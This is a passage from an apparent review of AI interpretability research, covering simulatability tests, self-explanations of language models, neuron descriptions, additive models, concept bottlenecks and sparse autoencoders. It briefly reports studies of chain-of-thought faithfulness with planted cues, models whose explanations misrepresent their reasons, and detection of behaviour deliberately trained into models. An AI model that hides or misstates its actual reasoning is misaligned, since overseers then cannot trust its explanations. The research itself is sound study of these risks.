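Here ℓ is the number of variables, constants and operations, n₁ is the number of operations, n₂ is the number of operations other than addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, and n₃ is the number of places where one of these non-arithmetic operations acts directly on another. The flu score has 11 parts, five of them arithmetic operations, and gets 79.1 − 2.2 − 2.5 = 74.4. The formula sin(cos(x)) has only three parts and would rank higher on length alone, but it gets 66.2 because a sine acts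 on a cosine.

The result is a rough guide that explains about half of the variation between groups, with an average error of 26%. It also extrapolates badly to long formulas, because those in the survey were short. For example, it would give a linear score with 45 features a negative percentage. Virgolin and colleagues combined the questions about outputs with those about behaviour, which they treated as a test of decomposability. But the variables in their formulas had no meaning, so neither type of question tested whether people understood what the parts stood for.

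Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, ran a similar study on rule sets, which are lists of rules that each link a condition to an output. They had 900 people use the rules to recommend meals or medicines for imaginary aliens, so that participants couldn't rely on what they already knew. The researchers wrote the rules by hand and varied their length, how often a condition appeared, and how many new concepts the reader had to learn. A new concept might be a word that stands for "rainy or windy" in later rules.

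New concepts slowed people down the most. Each one added about 6 seconds, so going from one to five added more than 20. An extra line added only about 1 second, and repeated conditions had no significant effect. People were 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out a concept each time instead of giving it a name. Lage and colleagues had expected names to help, and they suggest that definitions may make a rule set harder to scan. Naming anything used twice, as programmers often do, may therefore not help a reader who only needs one answer.

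None of these changes had a clear effect on accuracy, possibly because the instructions put accuracy ahead of speed. Participants answered counterfactual questions less accurately than forward ones, and usually more slowly. The results cover only 367 of the 900 recruits, because the researchers removed people who failed the practice questions and a few who took too long, so the general public would presumably do worse.

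### Shortcuts, memory and too much detail

People often avoid doing the full calculation. Bin Rawshan and colleagues asked 24 students to think aloud while they predicted a model's output from a list of weights or a small tree. Some students multiplied only the features with large effects and guessed whether the total was positive. Others ignored the sizes of the weights and looked at which features were high and whether each one raised or lowered the total. On counterfactual questions, some repeated a change they had made earlier, even though it might not work for the new case.

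In the main experiment, 340 people made predictions about wines or mushrooms described by six features. Those who could see the tree were right 75% of the time for wine and 79% for mushrooms. When they had to remember it, accuracy fell to 64% for both. People given weights showed no significant drop. Bin Rawshan and colleagues conclude that trees are harder to recall than to read, and that people can absorb weights more easily. A tree may therefore work well on a wall chart but poorly as a rule that nurses have to remember.

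Counterfactual questions were again harder. For wine, people given weights succeeded 44% of the time and people given trees 27%. The trees and weights only approximated a neural network, so someone could follow them perfectly and still get the network's answer wrong. In the forward task, someone who used the tree or weights perfectly would have scored 90%.

Seeing more of a model can make its output harder to predict. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked people to predict a linear model's estimates of New York apartment prices. The model used two or eight features, and participants either saw its weights or did not. All groups saw the same apartments and model predictions, and practiced on ten apartments first. People who saw the weights of the two-feature model predicted its output best. Those who saw all eight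 weights did worst, behind people who saw no weights and had to learn from examples. The same pattern appeared when the researchers repeated the experiment with lower prices. They attribute it to information overload, although they looked for this effect only after seeing the data.

Most people can easily do eight multiplications, so the participants should have been able to get an almost exact answer from the full weights. They apparently did not do the arithmetic. Unlike an experiment, an operation count measures what a careful person could do rather than what people actually do in the time they are willing to spend.

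Graphs can also be harder to read than their designers expect. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) reports a test in which 25 people had to say how a bicycle-hire model's prediction changed with the hour of the day. They answered 54% of questions correctly with separate curves for combined effects, but only 34% with heat maps, the usual display for pairs of features in a generalized additive model. Experience with machine learning did not improve scores on the heat maps. The sample is small, and the researchers did not balance the order in which people saw the two displays.

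People do much better on simpler questions. In *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026), participants saw short rules and equations for loans and online fraud and were asked how a stated condition affected the prediction. Between 92% and 100% of answers were correct. Participants in finance and risk most often chose a rule the study calls directional as the most practical form, while AI researchers preferred point-based scores. A high simulation score may therefore depend as much on the question and the reader as on the model.

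### How long is reasonable

The definition of simulatability depends on a "reasonable time", which Lipton accepts is subjective. He argues that human limits keep the ambiguity to several orders of magnitude, but that range is wide enough to affect whether many real models count as simulatable. At two seconds per step, a nurse with one minute can do 30 steps and an auditor with an eight-hour day can do 14,400, so the network with 61 parameters is simulatable only for the auditor. Doshi-Velez and Kim similarly contrast bedside decisions with scientific work, where someone may spend hours on an explanation.

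Memory is another limit. Lage and colleagues cite the psychologist George Miller's claim that people can hold about seven items in mind at once. An item can be a familiar group, so CIAFBINSA is easier to remember as CIA, FBI and NSA. A doctor who thinks of several symptoms as one syndrome can therefore handle a longer rule than a patient can. Working on paper removes much of this burden. Slack and colleagues define simulation as running a model without a computer, but in their worksheet they let people use Google's search bar for the last step of the logistic regression. A spreadsheet could run the linear model with 10,000 features in an instant, but the person would no longer be the one simulating it. A claim that a model is simulatable is therefore incomplete unless it specifies who the reader is, how much time they have and what tools they may use.

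### What simulation tests do not measure

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction* (Ross, Chen and colleagues, 2021) points out that simulation tests are popular partly because they work with any kind of model and computers can score them. It adds that such tests generally don't present the whole model at once, and that people can guess multiple-choice answers without studying the model. A participant might correctly follow ten paths through the tree with 1,024 leaves and know nothing about the rest.

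The tests also don't show whether a model's variables mean anything. Slack and colleagues named their inputs with letters, and Virgolin and colleagues used symbols such as x₁, but participants could still work out the answers. Researchers remove meaning on purpose so that people have to rely on the model instead of their own knowledge. Correct simulation also doesn't show that the model's pattern is true. Someone who adds 4 points for every vaccinated patient is simulating the flu score correctly, whether or not those points reflect the real effect of vaccines.

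Even the reason for a single prediction may remain unclear. Suppose a decision tree first splits patients by whether they smoke, then splits both groups by whether they are over 65, and predicts high risk for everyone over 65. The path for a 70-year-old smoker has two conditions, but only age affects the result. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) cites a proof that paths in decision trees can contain any number of redundant features, and adds that human decision-makers cannot, in general, remove the redundancy.

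People can also predict a model well but misunderstand how it works. In an experiment with 200 people, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, 2026) used highlighted graphs to explain the decisions of a simulated AI. Some participants predicted the decisions accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI was using. Predicting a model well may not improve decisions either. The people who best predicted the apartment model were no better at noticing its large mistakes.

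## Predicting a large model from an explanation of it

Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, have billions of parameters. Suppose a network uses each of its one billion parameters in one multiplication and one addition. A person taking two seconds per operation would need about 127 years to calculate one word of its output. Researchers therefore give people an explanation of the model and test whether it helps them predict what the model will do.

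### Scoring an explanation against a control

Participants first predict the model's outputs for some inputs without an explanation. Then they, or a second group, make the same predictions with one. The score is the difference:

gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

The control matters because people can often guess a model's decisions without an explanation. Suppose a bank's network approves or rejects 200 loan applications. People who have seen only some of its past decisions predict 124 correctly, or 62%. With explanations of those decisions, they predict 142 correctly, or 71%, a gain of 9 percentage points.

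A gain of 9 points is more impressive when there is little room for improvement. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

normalized gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For the bank this is 0.09 / 0.38, or 24%, so the explanations removed about a quarter of the errors. A negative value means the explanations misled people.

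The test also fails if the explanation reveals the answer. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's forward test, people see an explanation of the same input they are tested on. Anyone who reads "your debts are too high for this loan" can tell that the bank rejected the application, even if debt had nothing to do with the decision. LIME also reveals the answer, because it reports a predicted probability. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduces a score that controls for such leaks. The more common remedy is to explain some inputs and test people on others.

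### Five methods tested on students

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran the first human experiments designed to isolate the effect of explanations on prediction. They collected 2,166 predictions from undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. The students predicted the outputs of two kinds of classifier: one labelled excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used personal records to classify whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

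The researchers compared LIME with four other methods. Anchor finds a rule under which the model's output is very likely to stay the same. The decision boundary method shows a series of edits that would change the output. The prototype method shows the most similar known case, and the composite method combines LIME with these three.

In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and then predicted its outputs for new inputs. Next, they studied the same examples with explanations added and repeated their predictions. In the counterfactual test, they predicted the output for an edited input, first without an explanation of the original output and then with one. Hase and Bansal included equal numbers of correct and incorrect outputs, so that students could not succeed just by knowing the right answer. They also required a prediction for every input, because letting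 students skip some would favour explanations that cover only a few cases.

The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points. It groups the same predictions in two ways, by type of data and by type of test.

| Method | Film reviews | Income records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1.0 | 11.3 | 5.7 | 5.3 |
| Anchor | 1.7 | 5.0 | 0.9 | 5.7 |
| Prototype | 3.7 | 1.7 | −2.6 | 9.5 |
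| Decision boundary | −1.9 | 5.3 | −0.9 | 2.5 |
| Composite | 3.8 | 0.3 | −2.1 | 7.4 |

Only two of these changes were statistically significant: LIME on income records and the prototype method in the counterfactual test. Both estimates have margins of error of almost nine points. Even if no method worked, we would expect about one of the 20 comparisons to be significant by chance. The experiment also had no group that repeated the questions without explanations, so practice could account for some of the gains. Practice probably had little effect, though, because students using several of the methods hardly improved.

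Students also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the reasons for an output. These ratings did not predict whether the explanation helped students predict the model. On the film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. The composite explanations were among the highest rated but did not clearly improve accuracy.

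In one of the failures, the classifier judged a review positive, and Anchor gave the word "bittersweet" as a sufficient condition for that judgment. In the edited review, "teary" replaced "bittersweet", among other changes, and the classifier's output switched to negative. Anchor's rule covers only reviews that contain "bittersweet", so it did not help predict the switch.

### Language models that explain themselves

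A language model can explain its answer in ordinary sentences, and the explanation may apply to many other questions. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, tested whether such explanations help people predict the model's other answers. In one example, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca, because Morocco is mostly Muslim and people there don't commonly eat pork. This is reasonable about Morocco, but it would lead a reader to expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, and GPT-4 answered that it isn't.

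For each explanation, Chen and colleagues had language models write related questions. Human judges (GPT-4 for one of the two tasks) then decided what answer the explanation implied to each question and discarded the questions for which it implied none. Precision is the share of the remaining questions to which the model gives the implied answer. If an explanation implies answers to 6 of 10 questions and the model gives 5 of those answers, precision is 83%. Generality is one minus the average similarity between the remaining questions, so an explanation about all meat would usually score higher than one about pork.

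On yes-or-no questions that require several facts, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Step-by-step reasoning written before the answer was about as precise as a justification written afterwards. People's ratings of an explanation's plausibility had almost no correlation with its precision (0.012), even though raters agreed moderately with one another (0.388). As in Hase and Bansal's experiment, people's ratings were a poor guide to which explanations were useful. Chen and colleagues did not measure how well people could predict the answers without an explanation, so their figures don't show how much the explanations helped.

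Mayne and colleagues included that control and tested 18 newer models, among them GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models answered questions such as whether a patient has heart disease and explained their answers. Five other language models then predicted each model's answer about a second case that differed in at most two features. Over 7,000 pairs of cases, explanations raised the predictors' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, a normalized gain of 11% to 37%. This gain averaged 43% for questions about diabetes but only 6% for moral dilemmas.

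These averages include some badly misleading explanations. Depending on the model, about 5% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle against taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations did better by 1.7 to 4.3 points of normalized gain, which the researchers take as evidence that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. But the substitutes provided 88% to 95% of the gain, so most of it came from information that another capable model could supply, such as which symptoms usually suggest heart disease. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues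 (*Would this change your answer?*, 2026) found no sign of privileged knowledge in a different test. Models they trained to predict their own behaviour did no better than other models trained on the same data.

The form of an explanation can matter more than its author. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked three small models about passages of text and had GPT-5-mini predict their answers to other questions about the same passages. The table shows the range of gains in exactly matching answers across the three models, in percentage points.

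| Explanation | Gain |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning before the answer | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| Most influential sentence, in a fixed template | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Justification after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Influential evidence, rewritten fluently by a language model | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| Most influential word, in a fixed template | −1.1 to 0.6 |

The large gain for step-by-step reasoning does not show that the reasoning describes how a model works. Reasoning written by Llama, one of the three models, raised prediction accuracy by 24.0 points for Llama's own answers, but also by an average of 18.2 points for the other two models' answers. Even when the test uses a different question, an explanation can leak the answer if it happens to cover that question too. In one case, the reasoning included the fact that the passage did not mention an "Office of Eastern Medicine", and the new question asked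 when that office was founded.

Researchers can also train models to write explanations that better predict their behaviour. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) planted cues in questions, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. They rewarded a model when another model could tell from its reasoning whether the cue had changed its answer. This raised a combined score for identifying influenced and uninfluenced answers by 35 points. Similar training on more varied follow-up questions raised accuracy by only 2 points. The improvement also did not carry over to cues that argued against an answer, so a good score on planted cues may be weak evidence of how predictive explanations are in ordinary use.

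### Descriptions of single neurons

The same idea applies to parts of a network. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to describe the individual units, or neurons, of a smaller model called GPT-2. A neuron's activation is its value at a given point in a text. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) sets out the procedure. GPT-4 receives five excerpts on which the neuron is most active, with the activations rescaled to whole numbers from 0 to 10, and writes a description. Then GPT-4 receives only the description and predicts the neuron's activation on each word or word fragment of a new text. The score is the correlation between the two series:

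score = corr(predicted activations, actual activations)

Suppose the actual activations on four words are 0, 0, 6 and 10, and the predictions are 0, 2, 8 and 6. Both series average 4. The products of the paired deviations from that average add up to 44, and the squared deviations add up to 72 for the activations and 40 for the predictions. The correlation is 44 / √(72 × 40), or 0.82. Halving every prediction would leave the correlation unchanged, because it measures how closely two series rise and fall together, regardless of their scale.

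OpenAI's announcement *Language models can explain neurons in language models* released GPT-4's descriptions of all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. The company wrote that the vast majority scored poorly and that people wrote better ones. Researchers have since applied the method to sparse autoencoders, which re-express a network's activations as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once.

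These scores need a baseline too. *Jumping Ahead* (2024) found that descriptions of features from a random, untrained autoencoder scored much worse than those from trained ones, but their average score was still clearly different from zero. The choice of text also affects the result. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) scored each description on five fragments where the feature was highly active and five random ones. A neuron's weaker activations may follow a different pattern from its strongest ones. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) found a neuron that responded strongly to snow and skiing but more weakly to dog-like animals. Someone who saw only the strongest examples would miss the weaker response. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) concludes that choices about the scoring pipeline are the main source of variation in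 such scores.

Even a perfect correlation between predicted and real activations shows only when a neuron is active, not how it affects the network's output. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* therefore also replaces the real activations with the predicted ones and measures how much the output changes.

Karvonen and colleagues tested whether tools that read activations help predict a whole model's behaviour. They first looked for unexpected behaviour in real conversations and then edited the prompts to find its causes. For example, in 26 of 30 responses, a model called Gemma misstated the range of numbers that a piece of code could return. After the researchers renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only 1 of 30, so the original names had apparently caused it.

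The researchers then asked Claude Opus 4.8 to judge whether particular edits would change Gemma's behaviour. Given only the conversation, it achieved an AUC of 0.814 over 1,294 proposed edits. With any of three tools that describe Gemma's activations, including a sparse autoencoder, it scored between 0.808 and 0.812. GPT-5.5 also did no better with the tools, and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 0.793 to 0.654 with one of them. The tools' output usually covered both the edited feature and the behaviour, but rarely the connection between them. That connection was explicit in one tool's output for only 0.6% of the edits that changed Gemma's behaviour.

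Similar tools had helped researchers find unusual behaviour that others had deliberately trained into models. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that such behaviour is easier to find because it appears in the activations as a concept absent from the prompt. They did not let the predictor alter the activations, since that would come close to running the experiment instead of predicting its result. Their finding therefore does not apply to methods that intervene in the network.

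### Language models in place of human readers

Most of these newer results use language models as predictors instead of people, because recruiting people is slow and expensive. Chen and colleagues found some support for this substitution. GPT-4's judgements about what an explanation implied agreed with people's almost as well as people's agreed with one another (0.486 against 0.504, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). An older model scored only 0.339.

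*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) gives more reason for doubt. In a later experiment, it had 28 people predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. Explanations raised their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Explanations by GPT-4 and two other models helped language-model judges far more, raising accuracy by about 30 percentage points for a weaker judge and 15 for a stronger one. On the questions that people also answered, the human and language-model predictions matched only about 60% of the time, which is not much better than chance when there are two possible answers.

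The human sample was small, but it is worrying that participants' predictions were only slightly better while their confidence was much greater. Hong and Roth describe participants who abandoned a correct prediction because of a persuasive but irrelevant detail. In one example, an explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant used this to infer how the model would judge police officers.

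How much an explanation helps also depends on which language model reads it. The stronger judge gained less from explanations because it could already predict many answers without them. Karvonen and colleagues found that explanations from models they had trained to explain themselves helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific predictions that were often wrong. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* warns that using the same model to write and test neuron descriptions may overstate their quality. A gain measured with one reader may not hold for another, so researchers who want to know whether an explanation helps doctors have to test it on doctors.

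### Good predictions and the wrong mechanism

A high gain shows that an explanation contains information about the model's behaviour that this reader could use on these inputs, but not that the model computes its answers the way the explanation describes. Suppose the bank's network rejects people from certain postcodes, where most residents have low incomes. The explanation "it rejects people with low incomes" will predict most decisions correctly. Researchers would have to include high earners from those postcodes in the test to expose the mistake.

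Better test inputs can't always show whether an explanation describes what a model computes. If one program doubles a number by adding it to itself and another by multiplying it by two, their outputs are identical for every input, so no test of outputs can show which program is running. Mayne and colleagues treat normalized gain as a measure of faithfulness, but it is only indirect evidence of what the model computes. Karvonen and colleagues avoid the problem by defining an explanation as a claim about behaviour, not about internal computation.

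Training for prediction makes the difference more important. When a model's reasoning did not reveal the effect of a planted cue, Hase and Potts had the model rewrite the reasoning to say that the cue had influenced the answer, then trained the model on the rewrite. The added statement correctly describes the model's behaviour, because removing the cue changes the answer, but the model wrote it afterwards, not as part of the process that produced the original answer.

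A low gain doesn't prove that an explanation is false. The reader may already know the information in it or lack other information needed to apply it. Mayne and colleagues repeat an example in which a model's explanation compares the weights of a hummingbird and a pea to show that the hummingbird is heavier. To predict whether the model will answer that a pea weighs as much as a dollar bill, a reader also has to know what weight the model attributes to a dollar bill.

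Some models also give different answers when asked the same question twice, and *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that tests of faithfulness should allow for this. Mayne and colleagues estimate that even someone who knew the most likely answer to every question would reach a normalized gain of only 78% for Qwen3-32B. Open-ended writing is even harder to predict. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) points out that an explanation of a summary can usually only narrow down the possibilities, for example to summaries that mention an opening ceremony.

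Mayne and colleagues tested models that had no clear incentive to misrepresent their reasons. They leave open whether explanations would still help if a model were trying to hide its reasoning, and they warn that an average gain may not be enough where safety depends on the worst case.

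## Human-understandable representations: what each part of a model stands for

An explanation can predict a model's outputs without describing how the model computes them, so some researchers try to give the model's own parts meanings that people understand. A human-understandable representation is a set of inputs or internal variables that stand for things a person can name and recognise, such as a patient's age, a shape in a photograph or a topic in a text.

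### Decomposability and modularity

Lipton's decomposability requires every part of a model to have an intuitive explanation. A node in a decision tree might stand for all patients whose diastolic blood pressure is over 150, and a weight in a linear model might stand for the strength of the association between a feature and the outcome. Murdoch and colleagues' definition of modularity requires only that people can interpret some meaningful portion of the model by itself.

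Suppose the clinic adds chest X-rays to its flu model:

risk = f(age) + N(X-ray)

Here f is a curve and N is a neural network with millions of parameters. Staff can read off what age contributes to any patient's risk, because that amount doesn't depend on the X-ray, but they can't explain how N computes its number. The model is therefore modular but not decomposable. Modularity comes in degrees, and Murdoch and colleagues also count some neural networks with specialised parts as modular, though they say these provide only limited insight.

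### Inputs with meanings

A model isn't decomposable if its inputs have no meaning, but engineered features can be meaningful, depending on who reads them. In one project that Murdoch and colleagues describe, researchers worked with climate scientists to design three features for detecting clouds in satellite images of the Arctic, where cloud and ice look alike. A simple model using only those features agreed well with expert labels. In another project, an algorithm broke down images of gene activity in fruit fly embryos into 21 patterns. No one had named these patterns in advance, but biologists could recognise them as regions that later become organs.

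A variable's familiar name can also be misleading. Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, examined intensive-care records with a column called PFratio, which measures how well oxygen moves from the air into a patient's blood. Hospitals usually don't measure it in healthier patients, and the people who prepared the data had filled the gaps with the average, 332. Two of the models they fitted showed a sharp drop in the risk of death at exactly 332, a value that for many patients meant only that nobody had taken the measurement.

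### A coefficient that changes sign

Parameters can be harder to interpret than inputs. In Lipton's vaccination example, the sign of a weight depends on which other features the model includes. Lipton gives no figures, so the ones here for how many people in each group catch flu are invented.

| Group | Vaccinated | Unvaccinated |
|---|---|---|
| Older | 80 of 800 (10%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| Younger | 2 of 200 (1%) | 16 of 800 (2%) |
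| Everyone | 82 of 1,000 (8.2%) | 56 of 1,000 (5.6%) |

Vaccinated people have half the risk of unvaccinated people in both age groups, but a higher risk overall. The reason is that 80% of the vaccinated are older, compared with 20% of the unvaccinated, and older people catch flu ten times as often. A model that knows only who is vaccinated will fit the records like this:

risk = 5.6% × (1.46 if vaccinated)

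If the clinic adds a feature for age group, the best fit becomes:

risk = 2% × (10 if older) × (0.5 if vaccinated)

Taking logarithms turns the multiplications into additions, so both are linear models of the logarithm of risk. The weight for vaccination is +0.38 in the model without age and −0.69 in the model with age.

Both weights correctly summarise the same 2,000 people. The 1.46 comes from comparing all vaccinated people with all unvaccinated people, while the 0.5 comes from comparing vaccinated and unvaccinated people in the same age group. The parameter has the same label, "vaccinated", in both models, so a reader needs the full list of features to know what the number means. This is a difficulty for decomposability, because no one can explain the weight by itself.

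Murdoch and colleagues describe a dispute of this kind from a lawsuit over Harvard admissions. The university's research office had fitted a model of admission decisions in which being Asian and not from a low-income family had a weight of −0.418, a statistically significant disadvantage. An expert supporting Harvard accounted for certain other variables and found that the effect of race was no longer significant. Murdoch and colleagues consider both sides' analyses flawed because such tests can at best establish an association, not a cause.

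### Additive models

A generalized additive model adds up a constant and one curve per feature. One traditional way to fit it is to fit each curve in turn to whatever the others leave unexplained, repeating until the curves barely change. A newer version, the neural additive model, uses a small neural network for each curve and trains all the networks together. To make a prediction, a person reads the height of each curve at the patient's values, adds the heights to the constant and rescales the total. As *Neural Basis Models for Interpretability* (2022) points out, plots of the curves describe exactly how the model computes a prediction.

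Each curve is named after an input column, so whoever prepared the data chose the names. But a curve's shape, like the weight for vaccination, depends on the other features. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, give several reasons why the data may not determine the curves. The simplest is that raising one curve by a constant and lowering another by the same amount leaves every prediction unchanged. Researchers can fix this by requiring each curve to average zero.

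That remedy doesn't help when the features overlap. This problem, called concurvity, occurs when a curve of one feature nearly equals a sum of curves of the others. Suppose a clinic records each patient's age and years since their 18th birthday. A model that adds 2 risk points per decade of age makes the same predictions as one that subtracts 3 per decade of age and adds 5 per decade since 18, once the constant is adjusted. The plot for age rises in the first model and falls in the second. *Curve Your Enthusiasm* (2023) explains that any combination of curves that cancels out can be added to a fitted model without changing its predictions, which makes each feature's contribution hard to see.

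Features more often overlap partially than duplicate each other exactly, and partial overlap is harder to spot. Zhang and colleagues generated data in which three features, X₁, X₅ and X₆, directly affected the outcome, and X₅ was roughly the square of X₃. Neural additive models with the three correct features had an average error of 0.528. Replacing X₅ with X₃ raised this only to 0.539, a difference no larger than the variation between training runs. Random noise alone accounted for an error of 0.5. Someone who saw only the second model could easily conclude that X₃ affects the outcome directly.

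Chang and colleagues found a similar ambiguity in records of 6,172 defendants from Broward County, Florida, which researchers use to study predictions of reoffending. Additive models with similar accuracy led to different conclusions about whether the data contained racial bias. The standard Explainable Boosting Machine cycles through the features, so each can help explain the remaining error, and its curve for race showed a clear effect. A variant that always picks the most useful feature next showed little or no effect. Its error was less than 0.5% higher overall but about 6% higher for Asian defendants, a group of only 31. A flat curve for race doesn't show that a model's predictions are unrelated to race, because other features, such as postcode, can carry information about it.

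Defenders of additive models disagree about the remedy. Chang and colleagues recommend versions that build curves from small trees and spread the effect across many features, because these make possible bias easier to see. *Curve Your Enthusiasm* proposes penalising curves whose values are correlated. Zhang and colleagues tested this penalty on two strongly related features and found that the curves became less correlated but still depended on each other in a non-linear way. They prefer to show experts several models that fit about equally well, which avoids hiding the uncertainty but gives the experts more curves to read.

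### Concept bottlenecks

Additive models work best when the inputs already have names. A single pixel of an X-ray has a precise definition, but its brightness means little to a doctor. A concept bottleneck model therefore first turns the input into scores for named concepts, then uses only those scores to make its prediction:

ĉ = g(x)

ŷ = f(ĉ)

Here x is the X-ray, g is usually a neural network, ĉ is the list of concept scores and f is often a simple model. Before training, people choose the concepts and label which ones are present in each example. Training can then reduce two kinds of error together:

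loss = error(ŷ, y) + λ × Σⱼ error(ĉⱼ, cⱼ)

Here y is the true outcome, each cⱼ is a person's label, and λ sets the weight given to concept errors. The people who write the list and label the examples decide what the parts mean.

Suppose a clinic uses two concepts, with invented weights: risk score = 3 × fluid in the lungs + 2 × enlarged heart. For one X-ray, g gives 0.9 for fluid and 0.2 for enlarged heart, so the risk score is 3.1. A doctor who sees that the heart is clearly enlarged can change the 0.2 to 1, which raises the risk score to 4.7. Being able to correct an intermediate step is one of the main advantages of this design.

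The correction works as intended only if a score contains nothing but its concept. When it carries other useful information, researchers call this leakage. Imagine 1,000 patients who all have fluid in their lungs. Half are on an ordinary ward, where 20% die, and half are in intensive care, where 60% die. The intensive-care X-rays come from a different machine, and the network learns to give a fluid score of 0.90 for ward patients and 0.94 for the others. If any score above 0.5 counts as "yes", the concept is right for every patient. But the final step can still tell the two groups apart:

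risk of death = 20% + 1,000% × (fluid − 0.90)

This gives 20% on the ward and 60% in intensive care. The clinic would think the model was using fluid, when the whole difference came from where the patient was. If a doctor confirmed the fluid by changing the score to 1, the formula would return a risk of 120%.

Rounding scores to 0 or 1 prevents this leak. The model would then predict 40% for everyone, which is less accurate but matches what the concept can reveal about these patients. Adding "in intensive care" to the list of concepts would recover the lost accuracy without the leak, but only if someone realises that the concept is missing.

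Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, give two conditions that help locate the problem. The model and the user must agree on what each concept means, and the concept scores must determine the output. They check agreement by looking at how scores change. If an apple in a picture gets bigger, the model's score for size should rise, as a person's would. A bottleneck meets the second condition by design, because the prediction uses only the concept scores. This also encourages leakage, because useful information missing from the list of concepts can reach the output only through a concept score. The example fails the first condition, because 0.94 partly stands for intensive care.

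Barbiero and colleagues argue that developers can build such conditions into a model's structure, so that they hold for every input, instead of only encouraging them with a penalty during training. Their language models built this way performed as well as equivalent opaque ones, and they conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is "an artefact of model design". This is a good answer to the complaint that named concepts always reduce accuracy, but developers still need a vocabulary that suits the people who will use the model.

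### Disentanglement

Labelling concepts is expensive and limits a model to concepts people thought of in advance. Researchers have therefore tried to get networks to learn variables that people can name, without labelled concepts. In disentanglement, they train a model so that each latent variable tracks one independent factor in the data, such as an object's size or brightness.

Without labels, the data may not determine which variables to use. Suppose size s and brightness b vary independently, each following the same bell curve around zero. An autoencoder could store s and b, or it could store two blends:

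u = (s + b)/√2

v = (s − b)/√2

The blends u and v also vary independently and follow the same bell curve as size s and brightness b. The decoder can recover size as (u + v)/√2 and brightness as (u − v)/√2, so both pairs rebuild every image equally well, and reconstruction error can't be used to choose between them. A person can name s and b but would struggle to name u. Researchers who want s and b have to supply labels or an extra assumption.

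One such assumption is that only a few factors matter in any one example. If an image is unusual only in its size, with s = 1 and b = 0, the blends are both 0.71. A method that penalizes extra active variables will then select s and b over the blends.

### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers use this assumption to study networks that are already trained. A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated topics, so no single topic describes what it represents. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because a network represents more features than it has neurons, storing each as a direction across many neurons. In this research, a "feature" is a learned direction, not a column of input data.

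A sparse autoencoder tries to recover these directions. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard form:

z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The list x contains the activations of one layer at one point in a text. The encoder turns x into z, the strengths of the features, and σ sets most of them to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, and the decoder adds up the active directions to rebuild x as x̂. The reconstruction term, ‖x − x̂‖², is the squared error. The sparsity term, ‖z‖₁, is the sum of the strengths, and λ sets its weight.

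Suppose x is (3, 4) and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two, with strengths 3 and 4, rebuild x perfectly with a sparsity penalty of 7λ. The third alone, with strength 5, also rebuilds x perfectly, but the penalty is only 5λ, so training favours the single feature. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the strongest features. Real dictionaries are much larger. For one Google model, Korznikov and colleagues used 73,728 features, 32 times the number of activations, with 80 to 320 active at once.

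The features have no names when training ends. Another language model usually describes them and scores the descriptions, as GPT-4 did for GPT-2's neurons. The parts of the three designs therefore get their names in different ways.

| Design | Source of a part's name | Who decides | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive model | heading of an input column | whoever prepares the data | before training |
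| Concept bottleneck | list of concepts and labelled examples | people who write the list and label the examples | before training |
| Sparse autoencoder | texts that activate the feature | usually another language model | after training |

### Features that split or change

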